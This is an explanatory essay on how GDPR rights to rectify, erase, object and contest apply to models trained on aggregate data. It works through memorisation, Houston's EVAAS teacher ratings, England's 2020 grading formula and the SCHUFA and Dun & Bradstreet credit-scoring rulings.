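# Individual rights over AI systems that learn from people in aggregate

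## What the rights assume and what a trained model holds

Data protection law gives people rights over the information organisations hold about them. A person can ask an organisation what it holds, have mistakes corrected, have data deleted, object to a particular use, and challenge some automated decisions based on the data. In the European Union, these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

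In 1973 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, which advised the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed a code of fair practice for computer files. One of its five principles was that a person must have a way "to correct or amend a record of identifiable information about him". The committee let people contest and amend their data in administrative systems, which offices use to deal with individuals, but it did not list this right for systems used only for statistics and research. Nobody was supposed to decide anything about a particular person from a statistic, so an error in one entry could do that person little harm.

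Much of today's artificial intelligence falls on both sides of that line. A developer trains a model on data about many people. The result is an *aggregate model*, which resembles a statistic because its stored numbers summarise many people together and hold no separate entry for each of them. Organisations then apply it to individuals, to score a loan applicant or to answer a question about a named person.

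### The four rights

Four rights matter most here. Their wording comes from the part of the GDPR headed *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*.

- Rectification (Article 16) lets a person have inaccurate data about them corrected, and incomplete data completed, if need be by adding a statement of their own.
- Erasure (Article 17) lets a person have data about them deleted on one of six grounds. Among them are that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed them unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground remains. There are exceptions, for instance for freedom of expression and for research that deletion would seriously impair.
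- Objection (Article 21) lets a person stop a use of their data that rests on a public task or on the organisation's "legitimate interests". The organisation may continue only if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's, or needs the data for legal claims. Against direct marketing, an objection always succeeds.
- Contestation (Article 22) concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR forbids these unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is contract or consent, the person can at least demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the outcome.

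People exercise all of these rights against the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller has one month to report what it has done about a request, and can take two more if the request is complex.

Rectification and erasure depend on the controller being able to find the entry about the person who is asking and change or remove it without altering anyone else's. The GDPR nowhere states this as a condition. Its definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), and its rules apply to automated processing whether or not the data are arranged in a file. But Article 11, in *Chapter II Principles*, reflects the assumption. It covers controllers whose purposes do not require them to identify people. If such a controller can demonstrate that it is unable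 to identify the person making a request, Articles 15 to 20, which include rectification and erasure, no longer apply. They apply again if the person supplies enough extra information to make identification possible. The rights to object and to contest, in Articles 21 and 22, apply either way.

### A database row and a set of weights

In a shop's customer database, each customer has a row with a name, an address and perhaps an income. To correct the income, a clerk searches for the name and overwrites one cell. No other row changes, and the customer can ask to see the row again to check the correction.

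A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has nothing that corresponds to the row. It consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine its outputs, and the code that runs them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) describes how training sets these numbers. The model has to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", and at first its answers are close to random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make a likely word more probable, and repeats this across millions of sentences. If one of those sentences gave the customer's income, it shifted a great many numbers slightly, and the sentences that followed shifted the same numbers again.

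The French data protection authority, CNIL, calls the contribution of each piece of data to a neural network "diffuse" in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). It concludes that a controller generally cannot at present identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) add in *Models in the dark* that data protection law tends to treat data as either deleted or not deleted, a choice that does not fit a model working by learned statistics and inference.

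The developer may still have the training dataset, which is more like a database than the model is. CNIL treats requests about the dataset and requests about the model as quite different tasks. A controller can delete someone's posts from the dataset without changing a model it has already trained on them. Even the dataset can be hard to search by person, because a developer has no duty to keep names just so that people can exercise their rights. For example, an organisation that has blurred the faces in photographs does not have to keep the originals for that purpose.

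CNIL expects that controllers will usually be able to argue under Article 11 that they cannot identify anyone in a model's weights. Grasshoff and colleagues find the argument reasonable under current law and technology, but warn that a broad reading would turn it into "a dangerous loophole". The worry seems justified, because controllers that understand their models poorly would then owe people less than those that understand them well.

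### The average of 1,000 incomes

The smallest possible aggregate model has one weight, such as an average. Suppose a statistician collects the incomes of 1,000 people, computes the average, 30,000, and deletes the list. One of the 1,000, who earned 130,000, then asks to be removed.

The incomes added up to 30,000,000. Without this person they add up to 29,870,000, spread over 999 people, which gives an average of 29,899.90. The average has fallen by about 100. In general, if *n* people have an average of *m*, removing someone whose income is *x* changes the average by

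(*m* − *x*) / (*n* − 1).

For the high earner, the change is −100,000 / 999, or about −100.1. Someone on 10,000 who left would raise the average by about 20, and someone on 30,000 would not change it. With a million people instead of a thousand, the high earner's departure would lower the average by only about 0.1.

No part of the 30,000 average belonged to the high earner. Dividing their 130,000 by the thousand people in the data gives a share of 130, but the average falls by only about 100 when they leave, because there is also one person fewer to divide by. By the same method, a person earning 30,000 has a share of 30, yet their leaving doesn't change the average. The share is a bookkeeping convention, whereas the question of how the result would differ if the person had never been in the data has a definite answer.

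For a trained model, that difference is the *leave-one-out effect*, which is how much the model's behaviour would change if the developer retrained it without one person's data. It limits what erasure can achieve for a contributor. If the effect is close to zero, a perfect deletion leaves the model behaving almost exactly as before, and the person gains little beyond knowing that their data are gone.

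The statistician can remove the high earner from the average exactly, without the original list, by using the old average, the head count and the person's income. Neural networks don't allow this, because each adjustment in training depended on the weights produced by all the earlier ones. Measuring a leave-one-out effect directly means training the model again, and *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) notes that this soon requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Researchers therefore estimate the effect, for example with influence functions, which are formulas that approximate it without retraining.

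A small effect also doesn't guarantee privacy. Anyone who knows both averages and both head counts can calculate the two totals and subtract one from the other to find the missing income, 130,000. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, is designed to prevent this kind of inference.

### Contributor, subject and target

A person can relate to a model in three ways: as a *contributor*, whose data went into training; as the *subject* of an output, such as a chatbot's answer about their career; and as the *target* of a decision that someone bases on the output. Data protection developed around files in which one person was usually all three. For example, a bank held a customer's details, which described that customer, and used them to decide on that customer's loan.

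With aggregate models, the three no longer coincide. Suppose a lender takes the average from the previous example as the typical income of a district and uses it to set a credit limit for a woman who moved there last week. She is the target of the decision, but she contributed nothing to the average, so her leave-one-out effect is exactly zero and there is nothing of hers to erase from it. The lender also holds an ordinary record of her application, which includes her address. If the address is wrong, she can have it corrected, and that may well change her limit. But she cannot use rectification to change the 30,000, because it is a correct statement about other people. Her complaint, if she has one, is that the lender should not have judged her by her neighbours, and contestation is the right that comes closest to addressing this.

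Recital 162 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory notes printed before its articles, echoes the 1973 distinction between files and statistics. It describes the result of processing for statistical purposes as "not personal data, but aggregate data". The same sentence adds the condition that nobody uses the result to support decisions about any particular person. The lender has broken that condition, and so does anyone who trains a model on data from many people in order to score individuals.

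A model can also produce personal information about people who contributed nothing to its training data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues in which large language models predicted traits such as location, gender or income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. A model can do this for someone absent from its training data because it uses patterns learned from others. According to CNIL, the provider of the system is responsible for an output about someone if it comes from what the model retained in training, while the user is responsible if the model inferred it from details the user typed in. A false output can still be personal data, so the subject of an invented story keeps their rights over it. CNIL would decide borderline cases one by one, such as when a model trained on anonymous data writes clearly labelled fiction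 and coincidentally gives a character a real person's name.

### Memorisation

So far the premise has been that models hold only patterns, which is too strong for some people. OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and compares ChatGPT to a teacher who explains ideas without reciting the books. This is accurate as a description of the file format, since nobody will find a sentence by searching the weights, but it leaves open what the weights can be made to produce. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) point out that a detailed enough set of "patterns" can describe anything perfectly, including a particular newspaper article. They call memorisation "a difference in degree" from the rest of what a model learns.

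Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has *memorised* a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Memorisation in this sense happens during training and is a property of the weights. One way to reveal it is *extraction*, in which a user deliberately gets the model to output the text.

A correct output does not prove memorisation. A chatbot that says a woman with a Polish name was born in Poland may be right without having processed any text about her. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore count training text as memorised only if the model assigns it a higher probability than it assigns to similar text that was not in its training data. The model cannot have memorised the similar text, so the probability it assigns to that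 text reflects only how predictable the text is. The test can show memorisation, but a failed attempt at extraction does not show that the model has retained nothing, so a controller cannot promise a worried person that it holds none of their data.

An alternative definition builds on the leave-one-out effect, in the manner that *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) traces to a researcher named Feldman. Train many models on random portions of the data, and compare how well they do on a given example when it was in their portion and when it was not:

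mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this formula, known as counterfactual memorisation. The formula uses averages because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights.

The formula helps to explain who is exposed. Nothing else in the training data helps a model to predict a rare string such as a private phone number, so if the model can reproduce the number, it almost certainly retained that text. But Staufer notes that models often blur rarely mentioned people together and may invent details about them. Repetition leads to memorisation more dependably. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*,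 report that models are more likely to memorise data that recur often in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. The leave-one-out arithmetic can mislead when text is repeated. Deleting one of 500 copies of a biography changes almost nothing, because the model can still reproduce it from the other 499. To leave a *person* out, a developer would have to remove every copy, including those that other people posted.

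Aggregation is a matter of degree. A single average lies at one end. A large language model lies in between, holding mostly patterns but also some people's details nearly word for word, and regulators disagree about whether this makes its weights personal data. At the other end, methods such as support vector machines and k-nearest-neighbour classifiers keep some or all of their training examples inside the model. CNIL observes that a controller can carry out a person's request on these models themselves.

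### Which case tests which right

The first right is contestation. Formulas scored teachers in Houston, and pupils in England in 2020, all at once, and people rated by the credit-scoring companies SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria took their disputes to the EU's Court of Justice. The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, about whom ChatGPT generated a false biography, concerns rectification. Erasure is at issue when a contributor wants to be deleted from a trained model, and objection when Meta's users try to keep their posts out of AI training. A contributor's claim often depends on tracing an output back to the people behind it, and research on influence functions tests whether this can be done. Job applicants, authors and search users have sued as groups, which tests collective redress, a remedy for many people at once. Proposals for collective control of data would let groups decide how organisations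 may use it.

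## Scores calculated for everyone at once: Houston's teachers and England's 2020 exam grades

When a formula compares people with one another, each person's score depends on everyone else's data. The school district of Houston, Texas, used such a formula to rate its teachers between 2011 and 2015. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used one to grade pupils after the government cancelled their exams. Teachers and pupils who did badly wanted to contest their own results but had no workable way to do so. Both disputes ended with a change that applied to everyone.

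The two formulas are far simpler than a language model, so a person can work out by hand how correcting one result would have affected the others.

### How Houston rated its teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District judged teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, this progress counted for half of a teacher's appraisal at first and for 30% in 2014–15. The rest came from ratings of teaching and professional conduct.

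The district bought the progress scores from a software company, SAS, which calculated them with its Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). A "value-added" model tries to measure how much pupils learned with a particular teacher, whatever level they started from. In outline, SAS took the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils and compared it with the average growth across Texas for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the result was:

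Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error of that score.

The index put each teacher into one of five ratings.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

A teacher whose pupils fell 3 points short of the state average had an index of −1.5 and a rating of "below" if the standard error was 2, but an index of −3 and a rating of "well below" if it was 1.

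In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, which the school board took to mean those with a score of about −2 or lower. Principals were evaluated partly on whether enough of these teachers left. In the first school year 20.3% of these teachers left, and in the second 24.4% did.

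The district said it had not dismissed anyone on scores alone, but the court read the evidence differently. Four teachers had received letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them, citing "insufficient academic growth as reflected by value-added scores", and dozens had taken severance packages after similar proposals. The president of the teachers' union, Zeph Capo, identified twelve members whose long-term contracts had ended because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post without termination proceedings, so no hearing examiner looked at their scores.

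### Correcting one score out of three, and one out of 10,000

The district admitted that mistakes could happen. But in a list of frequently asked questions, it told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone. To change one teacher's information, it would have to "re-run the analysis for the entire district". It would also have to pay for the analysis again, and the new run might change every other teacher's report.

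Correcting one teacher's data can change other teachers' scores. In a hypothetical district with three teachers, pupils' test scores grow by 2, 4 and 6 points. The average is 4, so if each teacher is scored by the difference from the average, the scores are −2, 0 and +2. The first teacher then finds that someone entered the wrong results and that the true growth was 5. The average rises to 5, and the scores become 0, −1 and +1. The first teacher moves from last place to the middle, and the other two each lose a point, although nothing about their own pupils has changed.

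If there are *n* teachers and one teacher's growth was too low by *d*, correcting it raises the average by *d*/*n*. The teacher who complained gains *d* − *d*/*n*, and everyone else loses *d*/*n*. With 10,000 teachers and the same 3-point error, everyone else loses 3/10,000, or 0.0003. SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, so this shift would change the last digit for roughly three teachers in a hundred. It could change a rating only for a teacher whose score was almost exactly on a boundary.

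The real EVAAS was more complicated than the example. It measured teachers against the whole state, so a correction for one Houston teacher would move the average even less. But the district credited teachers with a percentage of each pupil's instruction. If one teacher had been credited with another's pupils, correcting the mistake could change the other teacher's score a lot. That would affect only one or two colleagues, whom the district could name, and it would make their scores more accurate.

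A new run was mathematically possible, and SAS would have done one if the district had paid, so the obstacle was cost. A cheaper option was to recalculate only the one teacher's score, using the old average. In the district of three teachers, this gives +1 instead of the correct 0, but with 10,000 teachers the two methods differ by 0.0003. The worry about changing other people's reports was also administrative, since a district can decide to apply only the changes that help people.

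### The ruling and the settlement

The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued the district in 2014. They asked the court to stop the district from using EVAAS scores to end teachers' contracts, and did not ask for corrected scores or money. On 4 May 2017 the magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, ruled on the district's request for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. He let one of the teachers' four claims under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution go forward and dismissed the other three.

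The claim that survived was about fair procedure. A public employer in the United States must provide due process before taking away a job in which the employee has a protected interest. Most Houston teachers had such an interest, at least until their current contract ran out. Under earlier rulings in that part of the country, the employer must give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them. Smith found ample evidence that Houston teachers could not do this. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not check the scores or hire anyone to do so. Teachers received a list of their pupils and the share of each one's instruction credited to them, but not the full test data for everyone in the comparison. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still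 could not reproduce the scores.

Smith used "accurate" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly by its own method and from the right data. He treated whether the method measured good teaching as a separate question.

The district's answer about recalculation put cost before accuracy, but the judge was more troubled by what it showed about the system. Smith wrote of the "house-of-cards fragility" of a system in which one teacher's wrong score could alter all the others, and concluded that nobody could verify their own score without the data behind everyone's. The arithmetic above suggests that the image exaggerates the effect of a single error, which barely changes other teachers' scores in a large district. Smith's conclusion about verification holds up better, because a teacher cannot check an average without seeing what went into it, however little each entry matters, and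 a fault in the code could affect every score at once.

Smith cited as precedent a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so nobody could retest them. The appeals court overturned the dismissals because the controllers had no chance to test the results themselves, even though they had been able to question the laboratory's director. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine while experts still disagreed about value-added scores. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed and said the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

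The claims that failed show how much room the law leaves for imperfect formulas. The teachers argued that the scores were biased and volatile, and so had no rational connection with the aim of employing good teachers. The district replied that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of pupils' performance to evaluate teachers, and that much of the academic community had endorsed value-added models. One of the teachers' experts agreed that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith rejected the teachers' argument, holding that governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". There is also a reasonable case for a common measure, since principals who rate their own staff may not apply the same standard, and plain test averages would favour teachers who start with strong pupils.

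The teachers' complaint that the system was too vague failed because the district had told them they could lose their jobs over low scores. Finally, the teachers claimed that principals had to align their ratings of classroom teaching with the EVAAS scores. Smith ruled that this was not the kind of classification that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers, but he found a genuine dispute over whether the district had such a policy. If it did, the scores counted for more than their official weight.

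The two sides settled the surviving claim in October 2017, before it reached trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, described the terms in *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to set up a panel of staff and district representatives to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The settlement would have allowed a system that teachers could check, but Capo said that in practice it ended dismissals on value-added scores, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already told the court that it had dropped its contract with SAS in 2016.

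### England's formula

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. These included A levels, the exams taken at 18 that largely decide university places. A levels are graded from A* to E, with U for a fail. Ofqual asked schools and colleges for the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject, and for the pupil's rank among everyone taking that subject at the school.

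Ofqual decided not to award the teachers' grades as they stood. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published on A-level results day, gives its reasons, which make a strong case for some kind of adjustment. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades were A or A*. The teachers' grades would have raised that to 37.7% in 2020, after a change of about one percentage point the previous year. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

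Some schools were also more optimistic than others. At one school that Ofqual later cited, 48.5% of biology pupils had got an A or better over three years, but teachers predicted that all of their 2020 pupils would. If such grades had stood, pupils at more cautious schools would have been at a disadvantage in competing for university places. The education secretary had also directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. Ofqual relied on the teachers' rankings because research suggests that people judge relative ability better than they predict absolute results.

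For each subject at each school, the exam boards used this formula:

P_kj = c_kj + r_j × (q_kj − p_kj)

- *k* is a grade and *j* is a school or college.
- P_kj is the predicted share of 2020 pupils at school *j* who get grade *k* or better.
- c_kj is the share who got grade *k* or better at that school in earlier years, which for A levels were usually 2017 to 2019.
- q_kj is the share of the 2020 pupils who would get grade *k* or better if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar results in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
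- p_kj is the same national prediction for the school's earlier pupils.
- r_j is the match rate, the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results were available. If the proportion differs between the earlier pupils and the 2020 pupils, the formula takes the lower one.

The formula takes the school's past results and moves them up or down if this year's pupils have better or worse GCSEs than their predecessors. The adjustment is multiplied by a match rate, which is lower when fewer GCSE results are available. In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7% of a school's earlier pupils had got a B or better. The national prediction was 43.7% for the 2020 pupils and 38.3% for the earlier ones, and the match rate was 0.89, which gives 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%. For 35 pupils, that is 16.6 people. The exam board rounded this to 17, so the top 17 pupils in the school's ranking got a B or better.

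The calculation did not use the grades that teachers had proposed. After the calculation, the exam boards spread pupils out on a common scale of marks and set national grade boundaries so that the country's results in each subject came close to a national prediction. A pupil's grade therefore depended on classmates, on people who had left the school up to three years before, and to some extent on everyone else taking the subject.

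### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide for very small groups, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight there. It measured size by combining the number of pupils in 2020 with the number in the earlier years:

H = 1 / (0.5 / n_2020 + 0.5 / n_past)

H is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. If H was under 5, pupils simply got their teachers' grades. If it was over 15, the formula alone decided how many of each grade the school received. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10. A class of 8 at a school with 24 earlier pupils has an H of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the formula for 70%.

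Because teachers' grades were generally optimistic, this rule favoured small classes. From 2019 to 2020, the share of A and A* grades rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 13.3 in German, two subjects with many small groups, but by 0.5 in psychology. The share rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size probably explains part of that gap.

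Across all A-level entries, the exam boards lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000. They lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. They left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. In its summary, Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of what the teachers had proposed, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

### A strong pupil in a class of ten

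Imagine a school where ten pupils a year take a subject and none of the last thirty got an A or an A*. H is exactly 15, so the teachers' grades have no weight. This year the teachers predict an A* for one exceptional pupil and rank that pupil first.

If the class as a whole has the same GCSE profile as earlier classes, q and p cancel out. The predicted share of A* and A grades is then the school's past share, which is zero, so the best grade anyone can get is a B.

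The pupil's excellent GCSEs might change the profile, but not by enough. Ofqual's report includes an example table of national results in which 36.1% of pupils from the top tenth at GCSE went on to get an A*. In the fifth tenth, just above the middle, only 0.5% did. Put the exceptional pupil in the top tenth, and the nine classmates and all thirty earlier pupils in the fifth. Assume that everyone's GCSE results are available, so that the match rate is 1. Then for an A*:

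- p = 0.5%
- q = (36.1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 4.06%
- P = 0 + (4.06 − 0.5) = 3.56%

In a class of ten, 3.56% at A* is 0.36 of a pupil, which rounds to zero. The 7.19% at A or better is 0.72 of a pupil, which rounds to one, so the exceptional pupil gets an A. National boundary changes could move pupils who were close to the next grade, but this pupil would have about 560 marks, and an A* started at 600.

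Better GCSEs would not have helped, because the pupil is already in the top group. One person can add at most 3.6 percentage points to a class of ten, and rounding up to one A* takes 5. With a second pupil from the top tenth, P would have risen to 7.12% and the school would have got one A*, which would have gone to whichever of the two the teachers ranked first.

The school's past results, the GCSE results and the ranking are all accurate, so the right to rectification does not help the pupil. Like the woman whose credit limit was based on her neighbours' average income, the pupil can only contest the use of other people's results to cap the grade.

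### How many pupils were like this

Ofqual knew about the problem before it released the results and looked for a way to find these pupils in advance. It published this work in December 2020 as *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. Its statisticians looked for pupils who stood out from their class by more than two standard deviations, either in their GCSE results or in the grade their teachers proposed. They kept only those the school had ranked first or second and whose calculated grade differed from the teachers' grade.

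Of 738,418 A-level entries, the search by GCSE results found 2,485 when it compared pupils with their own class, and 2,644 when it included earlier years. The search by teachers' grades found 2,272. Each figure is between 0.3% and 0.4% of entries. Only 701 entries appeared on both of the lists that used 2020 data alone, so the two methods mostly picked out different entries.

Ofqual then examined individual cases. In one class of twelve, the teachers had proposed an A* for the top pupil and the formula gave a B. The teachers' other grades were close to the formula's, and Ofqual thought the B was probably too low. In a class of 37, the formula had lowered a pupil's A* to a C, but the teachers' grades for that class were on average more than a grade higher than the formula's. Ofqual judged that the pupil's grade should be below an A* but could not say by how much. In many cases it could not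 decide either way, because nobody can know what a pupil would have got in an exam that never took place.

The figures do not show how many grades were wrong. Ofqual looked only at pupils near the top of the ranking, although it recognised a similar problem at the bottom, where a pupil whose teachers expected a pass could fail because earlier pupils at the school had failed.

Ofqual decided against correcting the flagged grades automatically, because the cut-offs were arbitrary and would have picked out some pupils wrongly and missed others. That is a fair objection to an automatic fix, and a much stronger one than grade inflation would have been. If Ofqual had raised all 2,485 entries in the first search, the share of pupils at or above any given grade would have gone up by at most 0.34 percentage points. It had already accepted a 2.4-point increase in A and A* grades, which came partly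 from its rule for small classes.

### Appeals, and the end of the formula

Ofqual intended appeals to catch these cases, but pupils could not bring them. A week before the results, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) explained that a pupil could not challenge the school's judgement because someone better placed than the teachers would have to decide the appeal, and Ofqual did not believe such a person existed. A pupil could only ask the school to check for errors in what it had sent. The school could appeal if its past results were a poor guide to 2020, for instance because it had recently gone from single-sex to co-educational or had unusually able pupils.

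This reasoning covers disagreements between pupils and teachers. But the exceptional pupil in the class of ten, whose teachers agreed about the A*, disagreed with the formula, and only the school could take that up. A successful appeal would not have hurt anyone else, either. In a later study, Ofqual proposed giving such pupils the grade their teachers had submitted, which would leave the rest of the class's grades unchanged. For pupils at the bottom, it suggested a limit so that nobody would overtake a classmate whom the school had ranked higher.

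Data protection law might have offered another route, since Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In a privacy impact statement, Ofqual (2020) argued that the article did not apply because teachers had supplied the grades and rankings, exam board staff would check and sign off the results, and the model profiled schools rather than individual candidates. The argument is weakest for larger classes, where teachers ranked the pupils but the formula set the number of each grade available and did not use the grades teachers had proposed. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled, in a credit-scoring case, on how much a human must contribute to a decision.

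Exam boards released the A-level results on 13 August 2020. Pupils, parents and teachers protested, and Ofqual concluded that the grades had not won public confidence. It apologised and gave every pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's. GCSE pupils got their results later that month on the same basis. Nobody used the appeals process that Ofqual had designed for exceptional pupils.

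The exceptional pupil got the A*, as did everyone else whose teachers had predicted one, realistically or not. The result was the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent, and at least 37.7% of A-level grades were now A or A*. Ofqual's *Summary guidance on appeals, malpractice and maladministration complaints* (2020) acknowledged that pupils had on average received higher grades than they would have earned in exams.

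Pupils whose teachers had been too strict gained least. They still could not appeal to an exam board themselves or dispute their school's judgement. Their school could appeal until 17 September, but only with evidence of a mistake, such as a clerical error. Pupils who suspected bias or malpractice could complain to the school, or take evidence of bias directly to the exam board.

### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

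The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving qualification taken in many countries, also replaced its 2020 exams with calculated grades. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* that the IB declined to publish its model. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, treated the grades as personal data and asked the IB to show that it had complied with seven aspects of the GDPR.

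On 8 August 2020 Norway's data protection authority issued a draft decision ordering the International Baccalaureate (IB) to redo its final grades, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reports that the authority objected to the IB basing grades on "school context" and "historical data", and gave it until 21 August to respond. The IB then adjusted its results and promised that no student would end up with a lower grade than before. The authority's order was still a draft on 28 August, when the law firm asked whether the British data protection regulator, the ICO, would now have to investigate, so the better grades came from the IB's own adjustment.

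The draft was nevertheless a bolder use of data protection law than anything in the English dispute. It applied rectification to the output of a formula, on the ground that other people's results were the wrong basis for a grade, even if every input was correct. It is less clear what a rectified grade would have been, because the students had not sat the exams and the IB could only have replaced one estimate with another.

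## Contesting a credit score: the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria rulings

SCHUFA, a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness, argued, as Ofqual had, that its formula did not make the decisions. It said it only calculated credit scores and its customers decided. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that defence in December 2023. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled on how much a company must explain about a score.

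### A score with three inputs

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay. The scoring company starts with records of past borrowers' repayments and defaults. A program searches for the weights that best fit those records, and the company applies the same weights to each new applicant. The model is built from aggregate data, but it needs the applicant's own details to produce a score.

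Suppose a company has fitted this formula to 100,000 past loans:

*z* = 2 − *m* + 0.1*a* − 0.2*n*

probability of repaying = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

- *m* is the number of payments the person missed in the last three years.
- *a* is the number of years they have lived at their current address.
- *n* is the number of loans they applied for in the past year.

The second line turns *z*, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. An applicant has missed one payment, moved in two years ago and applied for two loans. Her *z* is 2 − 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 69%. The bank lends only at 80% or more, so it turns her down.

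She replies that she never missed a payment, and the company finds that a clerk had entered someone else's debt in her file. With *m* = 0, *z* rises to 1.8 and the probability to 85.8%, and she gets the loan. The company can recalculate her score instantly without changing anyone else's, because it had fixed the weights before she applied, whereas Houston's school district would have had to rerun its analysis for every teacher.

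An applicant can have the input to a credit score rectified much like a row in a database, provided they can see what the company entered.

### When a score counts as a decision

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to SCHUFA's scoring.

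The parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, but disputed whether calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when someone else grants or refuses the loan.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly, noting that under a narrow reading SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision. The lender might owe her an explanation but could not give it, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

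The ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, it is less clear without this finding that a score is a decision. The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count as one. A scoring company whose customers really weigh other information may still be able to use the argument that failed for SCHUFA.

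When Article 22 applies, its prohibition holds even if no one objects. Even when an exception permits an automated decision, the company may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only in narrow circumstances. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide safeguards, including sound statistical methods, correction of errors and the chance to contest the result.

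The only German law that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was a section of the federal data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulates how companies use scores, not how they produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but added that without a valid law SCHUFA would breach Article 22.

SCHUFA also argued that the case was pointless because it had already erased the score, but the CJEU heard the case anyway. Erasing a score does little for an applicant, since the company can calculate another from the same details when the next lender asks.

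### What the company must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority told the company to explain the logic behind the assessment, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had not done so. The company had explained only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the information it gave her, her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

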